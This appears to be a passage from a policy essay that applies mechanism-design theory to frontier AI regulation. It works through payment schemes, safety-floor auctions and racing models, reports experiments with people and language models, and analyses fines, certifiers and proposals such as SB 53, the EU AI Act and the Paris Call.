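A developer therefore receives 1 for a high report and 1.5 for a low one. Before paying its rival, a high developer expects 3 + 1 = 4 from honesty and 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 from a low report. A low developer expects −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 from honesty and −1 + 1 = 0 from a high report, so both types expect to do better by reporting honestly.

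If a high developer thinks its rival is high with probability *r*, a low report is worth 3*r* + 1.5 to it. That exceeds 4 when *r* is above five sixths. A developer this confident can report low, rely on its rival to get the measure adopted, and gain the extra 0.5.

With only two possible values, the developers don't need these payments. They could adopt the measure whenever either of them wanted it, and honesty would be dominant. The mechanism is more useful when values can fall anywhere in a range. Suppose a hold is equally likely to be worth anything from −100 to +100 to each developer. No scheme can then be strategy-proof, efficient and balanced. The expected-externality mechanism is efficient and balanced, and pays a developer that reports *a*

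*25 − a²/400*

A developer that reports zero earns 25, because its rival then gets a hold exactly when the rival wants one. A developer that reports 100 or −100 earns nothing, because its report alone decides whether there is a hold.

If a developer values the hold at 20 and has the right beliefs about its rival, it should report 20. If it instead thinks the rival's value lies between −50 and 50, it should report 40, because a higher report then raises the chance of a hold more. The hold would then go ahead even if the rival would lose 30 from it, leaving the two developers 10 worse off in total.

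The mechanism doesn't solve the participation problem either. In this example, any developer that would lose more than about 18 from the hold expects to be worse off than with no hold, so it would stay out of a voluntary scheme. This is what one would expect from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

### Collusion and guaranteed payoffs

With two developers, the expected-externality mechanism has a safeguard that a Bayesian equilibrium doesn't normally provide. In the example with values of +3 and −1, a developer that plans to be honest has an expected utility of 1.25 before it learns its own value, whatever its rival reports. Csóka calls such a scheme a guaranteed utility equilibrium.

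The safeguard can fail with three developers. In Csóka's example, each values a measure at −6 or 10 with equal odds, and the measure is efficient when at least two are at 10. (A majority vote would work here too, but the example makes the payments easy to compare.) An honest developer's payoff, averaged over its own two possible values, depends on what the other two report:

| The others' reports | Expected-externality mechanism | Csóka's alternative |
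|---|---|---|
| Both 10 | 1 | 3 |
| One 10, one −6 | 5 | 3 |
| Both −6 | 1 | 3 |

Two developers can also gain by colluding. Suppose developers 1 and 3 value the measure at −6 and developer 2 values it at 10. With honest reports, the measure fails and developers 1 and 2 have a joint payoff of 1. If developer 1 claims to value it at 10, the measure goes ahead and their joint payoff rises to 6, while developer 3's payoff falls from −1 to −8. They don't need to know developer 3's value, because the same lie also raises their joint payoff when developer 3 values the measure at 10.

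Csóka's alternative processes the reports in order. If a report raises another developer's expected payoff, that developer pays the reporter the amount of the increase, and if a report lowers it, the reporter compensates that developer for the loss. These payments balance, and nothing the others do can lower a developer's average payoff. No group can raise its members' expected total by lying together while the rest are honest, because the rest keep their guaranteed payoffs and the total across all developers is already as high as it can be.

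The guarantee applies only before developers learn their own values. A developer that already knows its value is −6 expects to lose 2.5 under either scheme, even if everyone is honest. The designer still needs to know how likely each value is. The alternative removes much of the risk from rivals' strategies, but not the risk from mistaken beliefs about their types.

### A contest above a safety floor

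Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, use an equilibrium for a different purpose, which is to get developers to exceed a minimum standard. They model regulation as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins:

1. The regulator announces a minimum compliance level, which costs *p* to reach, and a premium such as a tax credit or faster approval.
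2. Each developer decides how much to spend on compliance and submits its model. It cannot recover the money if the regulator rejects the model.
3. The regulator rejects every model below the minimum and allows the rest onto the market.
4. It pairs the approved models at random and gives the premium to the more compliant model in each pair.

With only a minimum standard, developers would spend exactly *p* or stay out. In the contest, a developer that values the premium at *v* spends

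*p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz*

where *F(z)* is the share of competitors that value the premium at no more than *z*. For example, if competitors' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $20 million, a developer that values the premium at $10 million wins half the time. It spends $2.5 million above the minimum and expects to gain $2.5 million from competing for the premium. One that values the premium at $20 million always wins and spends an extra $10 million.

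Bornstein and colleagues report that, in simulations, the auction raises compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a plain minimum standard. The 20% measures spending on compliance, and how much compliance that spending buys depends on how quickly costs rise with the level of compliance. Both gains also vary with the standard. If values are spread evenly and the highest possible combined value of approval and premium is 1, their formulas imply about 19% more spending when the minimum costs 0.25 but only 12% more when it costs 0.5. Participation hardly changes when the minimum is very cheap or very expensive.

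The plain standard in this comparison comes with no premium, so the simulations don't separate the effect of competition from the effect of a subsidy. A regulator that divided the same total among everyone who met the standard would presumably increase participation too.

The equilibrium requires that developers know how their competitors' valuations are distributed, that they and the regulator agree on a single measure of compliance, and that every developer faces the same cost curve. To support the assumption that compliance costs money, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on a dataset of faces. As the share of images from the minority group rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4. The experiment is a reasonable example of spending money on better data to make a model fairer, but it is weak evidence that a regulator could rank frontier models by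 their risk of catastrophe.

Still, the design limits the damage from mistaken beliefs. If approval alone is worth more than *p* to a developer, meeting the minimum is better for it than falling short, whatever competitors do. Its beliefs affect only how far it exceeds the minimum. If the developer in the example wrongly thought that valuations ranged up to $40 million, it would spend an extra $1.25 million instead of $2.5 million, but its model would still meet the standard. But a developer that enters only because it hopes to win the premium may stay out if it becomes more pessimistic.

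### When restraint can sustain itself

A regulator may not need to design payments if developers already have reason to restrain one another. Fudenberg and Koh give exact conditions for this in their model of two firms and a rising safety threshold. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the risk of disaster as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the model's actual risks.

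- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The middle range exists because a firm loses less when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. Either way, it gives up some growth from its own progress, but when its rival also slows down, the rival's progress harms it less.

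If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm's future profits are worth 0.40 times its current rate of profit if both pace and 0.345 times if both race. Yet a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. In one case, a firm with a small lead would get 0.340 by slowing down until its rival caught up and then racing, but 0.345 by racing immediately.

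In this model, pacing still lets a firm that has fallen behind race until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. Pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, and if safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. A regulator that wanted both firms to pace would have to persuade the leader that its rival would stop racing once it caught up.

The firms also have to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a lag *L* between developing a capability internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot observe the capability. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. It keeps that lead because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed. The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by abandoning restraint.

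In the example, if the hazard is constant whenever capability exceeds the safety threshold, the formulas give these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A lag of 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that cheats bears more of the risk itself. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on undeployed systems. But with any lag, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

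Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about unilateral restraint. In the model, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on capability research. In the illustrative calibration, racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway.

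In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so they can reward restraint or retaliate against racing, whereas Gan's laboratories choose one research share for the whole period and can do neither. Real developers can respond to each other, but only to what they observe, so the lag matters. Gan also chose the model's inputs to illustrate a scenario in which laboratories race hard, so the figures of 18 and 69 months are not forecasts.

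### How people and language models respond to rivals

Experiments can test whether players' choices depend on their rivals as much as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play the race in which a setback can wipe out the winner's earnings. After each round, players saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

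Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the ceiling on the setback risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. These results are a problem for schemes that rely on finely tuned incentives.

The rival's last move mattered more. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of going unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just gone unsafe. One unsafe move can therefore set off others, which fits the concern that an equilibrium of restraint is fragile. Players who were ahead after a round of mutual safety tended to take fewer risks, although this was significant only in the analysis that included their first-round choices.

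These findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis done after the original predictions had failed. A player's choice also depends on the whole history of the game, so the rival's last move may not have caused the response. Participants risked only their own winnings, whereas a company's board might answer to shareholders, regulators and the public.

Pham and colleagues gave the same two-player race to seven language models, with 60 recorded sequences of play for each. They also measured how much each piece of information contributed to a statistical prediction of unsafe play:

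| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Most useful predictor, with its share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice (51%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in the race (44%) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single strong predictor |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Risk ceiling, for two of them (35–40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano acted unsafely about as often as people did, but it responded differently to its rivals. Average behavior is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a rival changed its strategy, which is what a designer relying on an equilibrium most needs to know.

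The responses also depended on instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafely in 20% of decisions when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as strongly risk-seeking, it did so more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven models in the comparison, so its results do not show that those models made the same mistakes. But a regulator testing a scheme with language models would need to check that they understood it before drawing conclusions from their choices.

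### Whether dominance is worth its price

The drawback of dominance is easiest to see in the example of the hold that could be worth anything from −100 to +100 to each of two developers. A regulator could use a Groves mechanism that pays each developer its rival's reported value whenever there is a hold, and charges each a fixed 16.7 either way. Each type of developer then has the same expected payoff as in the expected-externality mechanism, the decision is efficient, and honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

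However, the budget balances only on average. The regulator collects 33.3 if there is no hold and pays out 166.7 if both developers value the hold at 100. The designer therefore needs an outsider that can take the surpluses and cover the deficits. If the designer is wrong about the odds, the outsider may lose money, but the developers still report honestly. Under the expected-externality mechanism, the budget would still balance, but a developer that disagreed with the designer's odds might lie.

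Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) prove a much more general version of this result in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*. For any scheme in which honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium, there is another in which honesty is a dominant strategy, with the same expected payoff for each type of developer and the same expected total surplus as in the first. The theorem applies when each developer's private information is a single number that affects only its own payoff, the numbers are independent, and payoffs are linear in them.

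One of their examples illustrates the conversion. Two developers, each equally likely to be a high or a low type, want a permit. A rule gives each a 50% chance if their types match and a 25% chance if they differ. Each type's chance is 37.5% on average, but a developer facing a low rival has a better chance if it reports low. The replacement rule gives each developer a 37.5% chance in every case, so average chances stay the same and a developer can no longer gain from knowing its rival's type.

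The conversion does not make joining less attractive. If every type expected to do at least as well inside the original scheme as outside it, then no type ever ends up worse off for joining the scheme that Gershkov and colleagues construct. But the new scheme may make different decisions in particular cases, and its budget may not balance in every case. Those differences matter to states that have no common treasury.

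The equivalence generally fails when its assumptions fail, and several kinds of private information about AI violate them. Evidence of a shared hazard makes values interdependent, and Gershkov and colleagues show that a Bayesian scheme can then produce a strictly larger surplus. A developer that privately knows both its capability and its costs has more than one piece of private information. Developers that test similar systems are likely to get correlated results. A designer therefore has more to gain from giving up dominance when developers hold evidence about risk than when each developer's only private information is its own cost.

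A Bayesian scheme delivers these gains only if the designer knows what developers believe. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, ask whether a seller that doesn't know bidders' beliefs has good reason to choose a dominant-strategy auction over a more complicated one in which bidders also report their beliefs. They consider a seller that judges each auction by its expected revenue under the beliefs that would make that revenue lowest. Under suitable conditions, no more complicated auction guarantees more expected revenue than the best dominant-strategy auction.

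Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, extend this reasoning beyond single-item auctions to other decisions with private values and payments. Their extension requires, roughly, that a participant's most tempting lies be the same whatever the other participants report. This is plausible when types differ only in how costly a hold is, but harder to justify when they differ in several ways.

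Börgers's *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017), a comment on Chung and Ely's paper, argues that a dominant-strategy scheme can have the best possible guarantee and still leave money uncollected, because the designer could also earn fees from side bets. Suppose developer A thinks there is an 80% chance that developer C will report a loss, while B thinks the chance is 40%. If they bet 10 at even odds, A expects to gain 6 and B expects to gain 2. A designer could charge each of them 1 to arrange the bet, earning 2 if they disagreed and losing nothing if they agreed and declined to bet. This objection is weaker for a safety regulator than for a seller, because a regulator has little reason to profit from developers' disagreements, and large bets on a rival's report would give developers a new reason to interfere with that report.

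Bergemann and Morris found that dominance is equivalent to robustness to every belief when values are private, which is another argument for dominance. But the equivalence can fail when the budget must balance. There may then be a different balanced scheme that works for each set of beliefs, even though no single balanced scheme makes honesty dominant, so the designer has to find out which beliefs apply. That is hardest for rival states, which are the most likely to need a balanced budget and have the most to hide from each other.

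## Applying the tests to current laws and proposals

The results so far suggest six questions to ask about any real law or proposal:

1. Is the safe act defined and observable? If so, a regulator can fine violations without relying on developers' reports.
2. Does the largest expected penalty exceed the largest gain from a violation?
3. Do a developer's own reports set its burdens? If so, it has a reason to shade them.
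4. Who can refuse to take part? Anyone who can refuse has to do at least as well by joining.
5. Who covers a deficit, if the scheme pays for honesty or for participation?
6. Does the available evidence rule out the lie that matters? That lie usually understates what a system can do or overstates how safe it is.

### Three laws that lean on developers' own plans

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2, 2026. All providers must document their models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models classed as posing systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

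California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must normally report critical incidents within 15 days and give California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

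Regulators can check whether a company has published a framework much more easily than they can check whether it has done enough about a risk, and under SB 53 the company largely writes the standard itself. A developer that promises ten rounds of testing and completes eight has broken the law, but it would have complied by promising two and completing both. The law lists topics that every framework must cover, and customers and journalists can read the result, so developers face some pressure not to promise very little. But because the law penalizes broken promises, a cautious legal department has a reason to make fewer of them.

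The AI Act leaves more to the regulator's judgement. A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The provider's obligations therefore depend on its own claim, which a capability test cannot confirm. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, but these powers are better at exposing false paperwork than hidden abilities. California's SB 53 requires no outside audit, so it relies more on employees, whom it protects if they report dangers.

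The thresholds can also go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds designed before reasoning models arrived would have missed those models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the company and all its models instead. SB 53's revenue test goes partway towards this.

None of the three laws pays developers, so there is no deficit to cover. Companies cannot opt out while they do business in these markets. For example, Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it. The laws do not apply to a foreign state program with no customers in these markets.

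### What the maximum fines can deter

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Three percent of its annual revenue is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' worth.

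If inspectors never fine innocent developers, the detection probability must exceed the gain divided by the maximum fine. The gains below are assumptions that cover a wide range. The smallest might be the staff time saved by skipping a report, and $1 billion is roughly a week of revenue.

| Assumed gain from one violation | SB 53 ($1 million) | RAISE Act, later violation ($3 million) | AI Act ($1.5 billion) |
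|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 50% | 17% | 0.03% |
| $10 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 0.7% |
| $300 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 20% |
| $1 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 67% |
| $3 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

If inspectors wrongly fine 5% of honest developers, each figure rises by five percentage points.

The state laws can therefore make it worthwhile to file a report on time, but their fines are far too small to outweigh a commercial advantage. A court might count one course of conduct as many violations, but with a 50% chance of detection and the maximum SB 53 fine for each violation, it would have to count more than 20 to deter a gain of $10 million and more than 2,000 to deter a gain of $1 billion.

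The AI Act's cap on fines is much higher, but it is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so for a fast-growing company it is lower than the figure in the table. If revenue had tripled since then, the cap would be about $500 million, which would not deter a violation worth $1 billion to the company even if detection were certain.

The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Suppose a fifth of the company's $50 billion in annual sales comes from the EU and a violation leads to a six-month withdrawal. The company would lose $5 billion in sales, bringing the total penalty to $6.5 billion, and a 46% chance of detection would then deter a gain of $3 billion. The threat of withdrawal probably matters more to a large developer than the fine does, if the developer believes the Commission would cut off European customers.

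### Amodei's outline for federal legislation

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation on frontier AI (summarized in Parekh 2026, *AI*). Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. An agency would hold back models that reached capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

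The wait is the easiest of these to turn into a rule, and embedded evaluators could check a company's records for early use. But deciding what counts as a new model is difficult. Ball notes that developers already update their models almost weekly, so a company could avoid a wait by improving an old model in small steps. A law would need to measure total improvement across updates.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward developers for making models safer. But they provide weaker evidence, because a developer can hide a model's capabilities during testing. An agency that wants to block a training run before it starts has no model to test, so it would have to forecast capability, presumably from planned computing power and the results of earlier models.

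Blocking a run has a big advantage over a fine because the developer never gets the gain. Penalties then have to deter only secret or mislabelled work. Suppose using a model early is worth $2 billion, and evaluators detect early use 80% of the time and wrongly accuse honest developers 5% of the time. The fine would have to exceed $2.67 billion. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is 5.3% of revenue, which is more than the AI Act allows. Anthropic's earlier proposal, from June 2026, would have tied civil penalties to global annual revenue and raised them for repeat violations (Quartz, 2026).

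Critics disagree about whether all this would be enough. In *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's September essay that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties, whereas Anthropic's evaluators had no such backing. A legal power to block training would largely meet this objection, but not Karpf's other point, that the public cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself.

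Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Häggström (2026) considers hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If there were six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add at most 84 days in total.

OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. According to Parekh, they want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with each increase allowed only after safeguards are proven, but they specify no government role or enforcement. Their proposal would therefore give a developer no new reason to respect the limits if it expected its rivals to ignore them. The heads of the major developers had backed the general idea of slowing down in September, but *Dario Amodei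 Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's specific proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate but strongly agrees with Amodei that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. Both positions would keep other penalties available if the federal ones proved too small.

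The deepest disagreement is over who can refuse to take part. A federal law would bind American companies, so each could wait without losing ground to the others, but it would not bind China. Amodei argues that a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that the slowdown needed is much longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed, as slowly as competition allowed. If the lead were nine months, say, a four-month delay would preserve some of it, but a four-year delay would not. The case for a purely domestic law therefore depends on a short delay being enough.

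### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9, 2026, has no penalties, so no level of detection can deter violations. Compliance therefore depends on reputation, national law or each signatory's own interest.

Its clearest promise is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. An inspector could test this, but there isn't one. Developers also promise to disclose known risks, but there are no shared limits on risk, and developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives a reluctant company wide discretion to refuse it.

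Joining the Paris Call is voluntary, and some of the most important countries and companies did not sign. These included the United States, China, Google and Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine countries, but omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The texts also differ slightly, in that only the Dutch version includes verification among the areas that urgently need results.

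Macron argues for the declaration by saying that AI poses real risks to collective security that governments and companies have to address together. The French safety group CeSIA responded that the declaration has no means of enforcement, which is true by the second question. The most useful part of the declaration may be the signatories' promise to share information about serious incidents and early warning signs. They also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Restraint is easier to sustain when developers learn quickly what their rivals are doing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but two of the most important rivals have not agreed to share anything.

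### Certifiers that developers choose and pay

Under several American proposals, private certifiers would do much of the checking. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the usual arrangement, in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organizations that compete to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire these organizations. California's SB 813, which failed, would have offered certified developers protection from lawsuits. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five certifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

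Supporters argue that private bodies understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster. Ball wants several of these bodies to compete so that different approaches are tested, and proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

The weakness is that developers typically choose and pay their certifier. Suppose a certifier has *n* equally valuable clients, one of which ought to fail. If the certifier fails it, that client leaves. If the certifier passes it, the regulator discovers this with probability *r* and revokes the certifier's licence, which costs it all *n* clients. Strictness pays only if

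*r > 1/n*

A certifier with 50 clients has reason to be strict if the chance of discovery is above 2%. With four clients, the chance must be above 25%, and a certifier with a single client never gains by being strict. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so a certifier's reputation with other clients protects the public less than it might in ordinary financial auditing.

A regulator could remove the conflict of interest by assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a levy on all developers. Certifiers would then lose no business by being strict, and if developers paid no bribes, even a small chance of being caught would make leniency unprofitable.

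AI Frontiers instead favors mandatory liability insurance, which would put the insurer's own money at risk if its assessment is wrong. If lax practices add one percentage point to the chance of a $1 billion claim, overlooking them adds $10 million to the insurer's expected losses. That is a much better incentive than a certifier's fee. But if the disaster would do $100 billion of harm and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer's incentive reflects only a hundredth of the harm. Insurance also doesn't help if the insurer cannot tell which practices are lax.

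Under Ball's version, developers that opt in and meet a heightened standard of care are protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Suppose certification costs $30 million. A careful developer that expects $10 million in misuse claims would stay out, while a careless one that expects $100 million would join if it could find a certifier willing to pass it. The most dangerous developers may value the protection most, so the scheme depends heavily on strict certifiers. Amodei's position that compliance should not protect companies from liability avoids this problem, but it removes Ball's reward for joining.

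### A claim that cooperation can dominate

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, proposes a consortium of developers of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Members would register training plans in advance and share their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A verified violation would trigger automatic sanctions within 72 hours, including loss of access to the shared weights. According to Young, cooperation would then be the dominant strategy for any developer that wants to keep up with the most advanced systems.

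The paper's main theorem establishes a weaker result, that under three conditions there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which everyone cooperates. In this equilibrium, no developer would gain by deviating at any stage if the others kept to their strategies. Those strategies include punishing defectors, so the result depends on how rivals respond. Young also describes the outcome as a coordination game, where the best choice depends on what others choose.

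The conditions carry most of the result. In the proof, a developer earns *μβ* by cooperating and *λα* by defecting. *ξ* measures the security losses from punishment, *γ* is the boost to a developer's own progress from sharing, and *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the current one. Two of the conditions are

*β > γ + ξ/μ* and *ξ ≥ λα/δ*

The first condition implies that *μβ* is greater than *ξ*, and the second implies that *ξ* is greater than *λα*, because *δ* is below 1. The theorem therefore applies only where cooperation has a higher payoff than defection in the same period, even without punishment. For example, if the payoff from defection is 9 and *δ* is 0.9, *ξ* has to be at least 10 and the payoff from cooperation has to be more than 10.

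The full model also leaves out the temptation to keep breakthroughs secret. A developer's capability grows with its own computing power, expertise and sharing, but not with what its rivals share. Sharing a breakthrough therefore never helps a competitor catch up, and it raises the developer's own payoff for any fixed choices by the others. This makes sharing a kind of dominant strategy, but the result comes from omitting the main reason real developers keep secrets.

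Suppose instead that a developer's payoff per period is 11 if it cooperates, 15 if it defects, and 5 once it is being punished, which continues indefinitely. If the others always notice a defection, cooperation is an equilibrium when *δ* is at least 0.4. The proof assumes that they do, but elsewhere in the paper an audit catches a defector only 80% of the time. If each developer faces such an audit in one period out of five, *δ* has to be at least 0.81. The threat of losing rivals' cooperation also doesn't deter a developer whose rivals are already defecting.

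A second theorem states that the probability of defection is at most *1/(1 + pξτ)*, where *p* is the frequency of audits and *τ* is the time until the next agreed milestone. Young gives an intuition for it but no proof. The formula omits the gain from defecting, so the limit would be the same whether that gain was $1 million or $10 billion.

Young acknowledges that a laboratory could hide a small but powerful system from the auditors, that rival blocs might form separate consortia, and that the design handles new entrants poorly. Sharing weights also means that a member gains more from defecting as the shared pool becomes more valuable, because the consortium can cut off its access to future models but cannot take back the models it has already copied.
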